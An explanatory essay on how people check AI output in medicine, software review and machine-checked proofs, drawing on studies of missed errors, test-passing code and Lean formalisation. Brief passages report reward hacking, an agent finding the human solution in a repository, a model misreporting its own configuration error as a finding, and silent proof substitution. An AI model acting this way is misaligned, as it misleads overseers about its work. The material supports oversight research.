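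Suppose a patient asks what to take for a sore knee, and the AI's draft reply recommends ibuprofen with food. That is reasonable for many people, but if this patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, it could cause serious bleeding. The draft contains no sign of the problem, so the doctor will catch it only by remembering the warfarin or opening the record.

### Approving replies to patients

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues used a simulation to test how well doctors catch such mistakes. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors, either inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions.

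On average, the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty replies, and only one fixed all four. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that 13 to 15 doctors missed each error, and that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty replies unedited. If that range covers all four replies, seven to nine doctors sent each one unedited, and at least four others edited it but left the error in.

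In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. This looks like automation bias, although some doctors may have noticed an error and thought it too minor to fix.

Twenty doctors and four errors are too few to give a precise miss rate for daily practice. The doctors may have been less careful than usual because they didn't know the patients and no one could be harmed. But more than a fifth of the drafts had errors, and if errors are rarer at work, the prevalence effect could make doctors miss a larger share of them. The simulation also didn't measure how many mistakes the doctors would make when writing replies themselves, so it can't show whether AI drafts make care less safe. It does show that doctors can approve a harmful reply even when they have the training to recognise the problem, much as people who know that Noah built the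 ark will answer a question about how many animals Moses took on it.

Careful checking would also use up much of the time that drafts save. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message. If that is 7% of the total, it implies that a reply takes nearly five minutes (20 / 0.07 ≈ 286 seconds). Opening the record to check one extra fact could easily take a doctor 20 seconds.

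Better drafts would help more. Dartmouth researchers analysed more than 146,000 portal conversations and found that AI drafts often missed clinical context (Patient Care Online, *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing*, 2026). Adapting the drafts to how each doctor communicates improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26% (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). The gain in accuracy is more reassuring than the drop in editing, because the doctors in Biro's study also did little editing on drafts that needed it.

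### Information missing from notes

AI-written notes sometimes contain false statements, but more often they leave out something they should include. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 18 experiments on transcripts of 25 primary care consultations, mostly to compare ways of prompting GPT-4 to write the notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

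They counted a sentence in a note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a clinically relevant sentence in a transcript as an omission if its content was missing from the note. They called an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit counted | Sentences in the notes | Sentences in the transcripts |
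| Sentences checked | 12,999 | 49,590 |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Per note, there were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. The two percentages make the gap look smaller, a little more than double, because they have different denominators. The notes also contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, even though, as Asgari and colleagues stress, hallucinations were more likely to be major (44%, compared with 17% of omissions).

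These rates combine good prompts with bad ones, and GPT-4 is now old. Over one series of prompt changes, major omissions fell from 61 to none in 25 notes. But doctors in three Californian health systems also reported more omissions than hallucinations:

- At UC Davis, doctors rated 356 AI-drafted notes of their own consultations. They found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%, according to Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*.
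- At Stanford, doctors reviewed 100 summaries of hospital stays written with Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports omissions in 25% and hallucinations in 2%.
- At UC San Diego, ten doctors commented on 147 summaries of patients' records. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, counted 46 comments about missing information and five about hallucinations or other errors.

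An omission is the hardest error for a surface check to catch because nothing on the page marks it. Spellcheckers and programs that look up references can only check text that is there. If a note leaves out a patient's chest pain, the remaining sentences may all be true and well written.

A doctor has to remember the consultation or go back to the source to find an omission. In Asgari's data, the average note had 29 sentences and the average transcript had 110. To check for hallucinations, a doctor can read the 29 sentences in the note and look up any that seem doubtful. Checking for omissions without relying on memory requires reading all 110 sentences in the transcript.

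Memory helps doctors check notes on consultations they held, but it helps much less with a summary of someone else's notes. One of the San Diego summaries didn't mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note that the program had summarised. Someone meeting the patient for the first time would have had no reason to suspect the omission.

The hospital figures probably understate omissions for the same reason. The UC Davis doctors typically rated a note about four hours after the visit, and would not have reported any detail the AI left out that they had also forgotten. Asgari's reviewers, by contrast, had the transcript.

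### Overseeing an AI that questions patients

A doctor who reviews an AI's interview with a patient has no memory of the interview to rely on. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement with g-AMIE, a Google system. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios and described their symptoms to the system by text. The system was instructed to collect their medical history without giving individual advice, then write a note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and draft a message to the patient.

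Twenty experienced primary care doctors reviewed the results on a screen that also showed the full transcript. They could edit everything except the transcript, and then either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, they also reviewed cases in which less experienced doctors, or nurse practitioners and physician assistants, had questioned the same actors under the same rules. The reviewers didn't know who had handled each case. Another 19 doctors then rated the work as it stood before and after review.

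Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, so a doctor could oversee about five cases in the time needed for three consultations. That is a useful saving, but each review still takes more than half as long as a consultation.

The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing, in 93.3% of scenarios. Their edits seldom improved the diagnoses, however. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

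| Effect of the edits on g-AMIE's diagnoses | Scenarios (of 60) |
| --- | --- |
| Better | 4 |
| No change | 43 |
| Worse | 13 |

The raters also thought that the reviewers failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Even so, they rated the overall quality after review favourably in 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 35.0% for the less experienced doctors and 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The good final results seem to come more from g-AMIE's drafts than from the reviewers' diagnostic edits.

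Some explanations for the edits are kinder to the reviewers. When a draft is already good, most changes either make no difference or make it worse. The reviewers had no special training, and the raters may have had a different kind of clinic in mind. Vedadi and colleagues also report that reviewers consistently corrected made-up details, and the ratings may not have captured these corrections well.

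An omission can lead to faulty reasoning elsewhere in a note. In one potentially serious error, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of such pain as a reason an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A reviewer who read only the note would have found this reasoning sensible.

The system's notes were also much longer than the human clinicians' notes. Vedadi and colleagues think this increased the reviewers' mental load, and reviews of g-AMIE's cases did take slightly longer. In interviews, seven reviewers described editing as demanding, partly because they were writing for patients, other doctors and billing staff at once. They found g-AMIE's long paragraphs about symptoms hard to review and wanted bullet points. Vedadi and colleagues didn't test whether shorter notes would reduce the load, and shorter notes could omit more.

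### How much doctors edit

Hospitals can easily count the words doctors change, but the count is a poor measure of how carefully doctors check. At UC Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 of those notes. Doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the 960 notes unedited.

In a separate set of 356 notes that doctors rated, 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had never proposed. If the 14.9% of notes that doctors left unedited had the same error rate, about 0.8% of all notes (0.149 × 0.053), or about 60 of the 7,545, would be both unedited and seriously wrong. The true number is probably lower if the notes doctors leave unedited are mostly good ones, but edited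 notes can still contain serious errors.

The amount of editing also varied widely by doctor, with individual averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4%, yet gave a perfect safety score to all 26 notes they rated. They may simply have wanted a different kind of note.

Doctors' edits to AI-drafted notes usually concern clinical facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes at UC Irvine. Forty percent of the passages involved changes to tests, procedures or orders, and 27.3% involved medication, but only 7.2% involved tone or degree of certainty. The doctors who made these edits were reading for meaning, although the sample left out notes that nobody had edited.

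Many edits add information. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026), doctors added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted 2,274. The median note gained 50 words and lost none. This pattern fits with omissions being the main problem, although some additions may be things nobody said aloud during the visit.

*For the record*, a 2026 review of research on AI scribes, cites simulations in which editing a draft note took an average of 4.5 minutes. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. The effort can be worthwhile, since human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which are easier to notice than a missing symptom.

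Data from 14 American emergency departments suggest that AI drafts don't shorten the editing stage. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared each clinician's AI-assisted notes with the same clinician's ordinary ones. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note, but active editing time was about the same (a median difference of 0.17 minutes). Editing time was counted from the first keystroke or click after a draft existed, excluding pauses of more than a minute, so it left out the time saved by not writing a first draft and some of the time clinicians spent reading without typing or clicking.

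Doctors can greatly overestimate how much time AI saves them. At Stanford, nearly a third thought it saved them more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured average saving was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. The doctors did report less exhaustion, so the summaries may have made the work easier without making it much faster.

### Doses, readability scores and links to the transcript

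Software could direct doctors to the parts of a draft that most need attention. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes a system that does this for medication instructions. The system sends a draft to a human reviewer if the text is too hard to read, if a dose, time or route (such as by mouth) contradicts the patient's medication data, or if a warning about a known risk is missing. The paper reports no user study, so the system's effect on missed errors is unknown.

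Comparing doses is the most promising of these checks because it is fast and a mismatch is often a real error. Guo and colleagues describe a draft with "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, which the doctor corrected to 500 mg. A program could have flagged the error if the record contained the prescription.

This comparison can fail if the record is out of date, though. One of the most serious errors at UC Davis was a note that wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. If the record still listed the old dose, the comparison would miss this error and would flag a correct note that gave the new dose.

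A structured record can also reveal some omissions, because it lists things that ought to be in the draft. A program can check whether every current drug appears in a summary, or whether a reply that recommends ibuprofen mentions the patient's warfarin. It can't check for a symptom that the patient mentioned only in conversation.

Readability scores typically depend on the length of words and sentences, so they give some indication of whether a patient will understand a text, but almost none of whether it is true. "Take two tablets a day" and "Take ten tablets a day" get the same score, and deleting a complicated warning can improve the score.

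Linking each sentence of a note to the part of the transcript that supports it should make hallucinations quicker to check. The Stanford system added citations to its summaries for this reason. Its low hallucination rate is encouraging, but the effect of the citations is unclear because the study didn't report results with and without them.

These links don't lead the doctor to omissions, because omitted information has no sentence in the note to link from. A program could highlight the parts of the transcript that nothing in the note links to. If each of the 29 sentences in an average note drew on two transcript sentences, 52 of the 110 transcript sentences would be unused, and at Asgari's rates about four of those would be omissions. The doctor would have about half as much to read, but most of it would be greetings, repetition and small talk.

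A language model could sort through those 52 sentences and show the doctor only the relevant ones. Asgari and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, in which AI screens first and clinicians check a sample of the results. That sample would have to include the sentences the AI had dismissed, because any symptoms it missed would be among them.

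## Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers can leave more of their checking to software than doctors can, partly because they can run code and see what it does. When a programmer or an AI agent proposes a change to a shared program, usually as a "pull request", automatic checks run first. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the program, then reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the program.

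### What the automatic checks establish

| Check | What it does | What a pass shows | A fault it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formatting and style ("linting") | Compares the code with rules on layout and style | The code follows those rules | A tidy function that gives wrong answers |
| Type checking | Looks for data of the wrong kind, such as a name where the program needs a number | The kinds of data match | A price in dollars where the program needs cents |
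| Security scan | Searches for a list of dangerous patterns | None of those patterns turned up | A page that shows customers each other's orders |
| Tests | Run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers | The code works on those inputs | Wrong answers on other inputs |

Style rules, type checks and security scans usually examine only the text of the code. Tests check its behaviour, so they fall somewhere between surface checks and meaning checks. Running a test takes no understanding, but somebody has to understand the program well enough to choose the inputs and work out the right answers. That person does the difficult part once, and a computer can then repeat the test thousands of times with almost no further effort.

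Writing rules for a security scan also takes understanding. A senior engineer can write a new rule for the scanner Semgrep in an afternoon to catch a mistake that AI agents keep making, according to *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026).

None of these checks shows whether anybody needed the change, whether it fits the design of the rest of the program, or whether the next programmer can maintain it. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) that plenty of AI-written code still runs correctly without being useful. It may solve the wrong problem or one that no user has, or treat a symptom rather than the cause.

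### A function that passes its tests

Suppose a restaurant app needs a function that splits a bill equally, in whole cents. An AI agent writes this one in Python:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents: int, people: int) -> list[int]:
    share = total_cents // people
    return [share] * people
```

The `//` divides and drops any remainder. The function passes all three of its tests:

| Bill | People | Right answer | Function's answer |
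| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 cents | 3 | 300 each | 300 each |
| 1,000 cents | 4 | 250 each | 250 each |
| 500 cents | 1 | 500 | 500 |

The code is also tidy, its types match, and it contains nothing dangerous. But if three people split 1,000 cents, the function charges them 333 each, and the restaurant is a cent short. The tests miss this because all three bills divide evenly. People often test with round numbers, since the right answers are easy to work out. Three random bills, each split three ways, would have had a 96% chance of including at least one that doesn't divide evenly (1 − (1/3)³).

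A better test would try many random bills and check that the shares add up to the total. This function would fail it, but a function that charged the first person everything and the others nothing would pass, so the test also needs a rule that no two shares may differ by more than a cent. Somebody has to think of each rule, and even a formal proof covering every possible bill would show only that the function obeys the rules somebody had written down. If the diners wanted to pay for what each of them had ordered, the function would be useless even if it split the bill evenly.

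Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict because programmers write them to validate one particular change. A test that required shares of 334, 333 and 333 would reject a function that charged the extra cent to the last person, although either answer is fine.

Sometimes the instructions don't specify the right behaviour. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes an agent that wrote a function to apply an operation to every item in a list. The agent's function skipped any gaps in the list and returned the list afterwards, while the human programmer's version did neither. The tests didn't cover these differences, and METR's reviewer wasn't sure which treatment of gaps was right.

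### Test results compared with maintainers' judgments

That function came from a study of 18 real tasks in two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them, and METR ran the tests the programmers had written for their own solutions. The agent passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

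METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main function wrong or missing | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
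| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Some of these problems don't need a human reviewer. Three of the four attempts that passed the tests had formatting, linting or type errors, most of which other automatic checks could probably have caught. It takes more judgment to tell whether documentation is good enough or code is readable.

An attempt that isn't ready to merge can still save time. METR estimated that the four attempts that passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes of repairs, about a third of the time the original programmers took. But METR made these rough estimates by comparing each attempt with the human solution. A maintainer wouldn't have that solution and would have to find the faults first.

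METR (2026) made a larger comparison, this time with the software's own maintainers as judges. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, the benchmark's grader runs two sets of tests on each change. One set fails before the problem is fixed and should pass afterwards. The other already passes and should still pass after the change, to confirm that the change hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

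METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers, or 35 points higher without the adjustment.

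Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests:

- The code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.
- The change broke other parts of the program.
- It didn't solve the problem.

The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests but didn't work properly. Claude Opus 4 failed fewer tests and produced more changes whose only fault was poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

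The tests seldom rejected good work. Maintainers also reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one. METR didn't choose these changes at random, but a failed test seems to be much stronger evidence against a change than a passed test is in its favour.

Tests can therefore shorten the review queue without replacing the reviewer. If 60 of 100 AI-written changes pass, a maintainer can skip the other 40. At an assumed 20 minutes per review, that saves about 13 of 33 hours. The maintainer still has to read all 60 that passed, because the test results don't show which half to reject.

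The comparison put the models at a disadvantage by giving them only one attempt at each task, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But METR also told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, and current models probably do better. Lamb's complaint about code that solves the wrong problem dates from December 2026, though, so even with newer models, someone still has to judge whether a change is worth having.

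### Hand grading at Epoch AI

Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in ways that people notice when they read the work. Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, including coding, data analysis and research planning, and has people grade the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met those standards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but people gave GPT-6.2 Astra's work an average grade of 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2's.

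The previous versions of the two models showed no such gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Both averaged 65% in an earlier round of hand grading, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Models with similar index scores can therefore receive equal grades or very different ones. However, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round had 11 tasks. If the November round was about as small, a few tasks could account for much of the 17-point gap.

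A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements on the graders' list. A person may have more than 35% of the work left to do, because the model may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program could easily count the empty answers, but a reviewer had to understand the experiment to see that the limit had caused them.

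Some tasks now need less review. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate chart-making in their daily work.

### How much code there is to review

The best measurements of reviewers' workload come from Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard, who analysed engineering data from 718 firms. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of their paper, reports that firms wrote about 30% more lines of code after adopting coding agents but didn't complete significantly more tasks. Pull requests stayed the same size on average, but reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often. Cross, who seems to be describing the same paper, reports that the rate of these requests was originally 13% and that review time rose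 by 49%.

If pull requests stayed the same size, 30% more code would mean about 30% more pull requests. If each also took 49% more of a reviewer's time, total review work would nearly double (1.3 × 1.49 ≈ 1.94). That is probably too high, because "review time" in such data can include the time a change waits for someone to open it. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the only senior engineer who could approve changes on the project could look at the junior's work about once a week.

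Pipeline Mag argues that the doubling of requests points to worse drafts, so adding reviewers may address the wrong problem. That is plausible, but the firms chose when to adopt agents, and some may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would also increase requests.

Open-source projects have less control over their workload because strangers can submit changes. Lamb reports that DataFusion went from about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and that the number of accounts submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours.

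Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, complains about both the number and size of changes, whereas size stayed flat in the Harvard data. Many of the changes come with long descriptions and plenty of tests but little about the problem they are meant to solve. Writing all that used to take a person hours, which was some evidence that the contributor cared about the project, but an agent can now produce it from a one-sentence prompt.

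Surveys and interviews also point to a heavier load, although they rely on what people say about their work and don't measure how long it takes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) combines 24 interviews with a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Reviewers faced more and larger changes, and people sometimes took too little responsibility for code that an AI had helped them write. Those who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up. AI review may still help, because the people with the most to review may be the most likely to try it.

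The person submitting an AI-written change can do some of the work before the reviewer sees it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, found that the effort of reviewing such a change depended on how the submitter presented it. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automatic checks that it worked, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, the reviewer has to work out what the change is for as well as whether it is right.

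*Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) recommends asking an AI for small, well-defined pieces of code. For example, a reviewer can check a test for one payment function much more easily than all the code behind a shopping cart. The advice is sensible, but it rests mostly on practitioners' posts, with no measurements of reviewing time.

Reviewers may also worry about being blamed for code they didn't write. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company a year after it began adopting AI. They found anxiety about accountability and heavier workloads, even among people who accepted the technology. To answer for AI-written code, people had to build the understanding they would otherwise have gained by writing it.

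### Permission prompts

People also have to review what a coding agent does while it is working. Many agents can run commands on the user's computer but ask for permission first. Suppose an agent is asked to empty a folder called "build". The command `rm -rf build/*` deletes the folder's contents. With one extra space, `rm -rf build /*` deletes the folder and then tries to delete everything else on the computer. Someone who has just approved fifty harmless commands could easily approve that one too.

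A program can block any command that touches files outside the project, however tired the user is. Deciding whether the agent should delete a file inside the project is harder to automate, because it depends on whether anybody still needs the file.

The share of prompts that users approve is a poor measure of how carefully they read. If 99% of commands are harmless, a careful user will approve about 99% of them, and a careless user will approve slightly more. A company could learn more by planting harmful commands in a safe test environment and counting how many its users approve, much as researchers planted known targets in visual search studies.

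### Training a model against the tests

Developers also use tests to train coding models. The model attempts a problem many times, a program runs the tests on each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to write code like the attempts that passed. Nobody has to read the code, so developers can do this on a huge scale. It often works, because the easiest way to pass a good set of tests is usually to solve the problem.

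But the model gets the same reward however it passes the tests. A bill-splitting function that just stored the three right answers and looked them up would earn as much as one that worked for every bill. The model would get nothing for clear names, good documentation or a sensible design unless the developers rewarded them separately.

METR warned in 2025 that optimising for automatic scores might not make programmers more productive and could encourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In June of that year, it had already reported increasingly clear examples of leading models trying to cheat on its tasks.

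Hiding the tests from a model makes it much harder for the model to write code that works only on the test inputs. METR hid the tests in its 2025 study and found no such code. In several runs, however, the agent found the human programmer's solution in the project's public code repository, and METR had to exclude those runs.

Hidden tests also reward only what they measure. If no hidden test includes a bill that doesn't divide evenly, a model's code can lose the leftover cent every time and still pass. Developers can add more varied tests. They can also have a second model score the code's design and readability, but the coding model may then learn to write whatever the second model scores highly. To find out whether the code has really improved, developers need maintainers to read a sample of it, including changes that passed every test.

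## Machine-checked mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof covers every case, while a test shows only that code works on the inputs somebody chose. If people or AI models write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant can check that the proof is valid without anybody reading it. The results below all use a proof assistant called Lean.

A small part of Lean, the kernel, has the final say. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. For example, Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Two rules define addition:

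- n + 0 = n
- n + S(m) = S(n + m)

To confirm that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel can apply these rules until both sides match:

2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4

Checking each step means matching symbols against a rule, which takes no understanding of numbers. The same procedure works for proofs that few people could follow.

Expert reading is far slower. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a handwritten manuscript, but he couldn't explain the idea behind it. He gave up on fully understanding some famous proofs and trusts that others have read them. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers at once. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, three that came without Lean code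 have already been retracted over a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean's kernel is meant to catch.

Machines can do most of the work of formal checking. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Anyone with a big enough computer can then rerun the check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Xena reports that running it required a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

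The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Lean has had at least one bug that affected its soundness, its guarantee to reject false proofs. Lean also lets authors mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" or add their own axioms, but a program can easily find these.

### A false theorem that passes the check

The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers x, y and z. It says that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

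```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This looks right, but in Lean the symbol ℕ includes 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false, and a disproof takes three lines:

```lean
theorem fermat_is_false : ¬ Fermat := by
  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The second line assumes the statement, and the third applies it to x = y = z = 0 and n = 3, which gives a contradiction. A company could truthfully announce that Lean had accepted this proof, even though the real theorem was proved in the 1990s. Requiring x, y and z to be greater than 0 fixes the mistake.

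A mistake in a definition can also make a hard theorem trivial. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and mathematicians have looked for odd perfect numbers for centuries. If the formal definition accidentally counts a number among its own divisors, 1 becomes perfect because 1 = 1, and "an odd perfect number exists" has a one-line proof. The theorem would look fine, so a reader would have to read the definition to find the fault. Trying to prove that 6 is perfect would also expose it, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12, not 6.

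Definitions can be very long. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena counts about 5,600 lines that contain the crucial definitions. If each line takes 30 seconds, an expert would need about 47 hours to read those 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are among the most complicated entries on the list.

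The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. The reasoning works only for theorems that a slip would make false. It doesn't rule out slips that make the proof easier, like the one about perfect numbers.

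### How well AI translates mathematics into Lean

AI models now do much of the translation of ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, known as autoformalisation. Compiling is a poor test of a translation, since the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem also compiles. A stricter test is to have an expert write a separate formal version and then prove in Lean that the two are equivalent, but this requires an expert for every statement. Having another model translate the code back into English for comparison takes less expert time, but that model may misread the code in the same way as the first.

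Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem. The 13% figure doesn't show how often the code for the other 87% expresses the theorem's meaning correctly.

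A formal proof may differ from the written one even when the theorem is the same. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement and asked for that proof in Lean. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x = 0, although the original expression equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean therefore confirmed the statement without checking the written proof.

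Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. The researchers don't claim the paper is wrong. The difference matters little to someone who wants to know whether the main theorem is true, but a mathematician who reuses the lemma would be relying on a version that Lean hasn't checked.

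They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result concerns all possible texts and doesn't prevent people from checking a particular one, just as programmers can show that many programs stop even though no method works for all of them.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

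On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. Refuting it requires an algorithm whose exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough.

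Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, gives the main factor in the new algorithm's running time as

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, the fraction multiplying n is 1 when n = 2¹⁶, 1/2 when n = 2²⁵⁶ and 1/16 when n = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. It keeps shrinking towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed c > 0.

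OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, so the sharper bound rests on the written proof. A day after the announcement, Szeider reported in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that he had checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. That bound is still subexponential, which is enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

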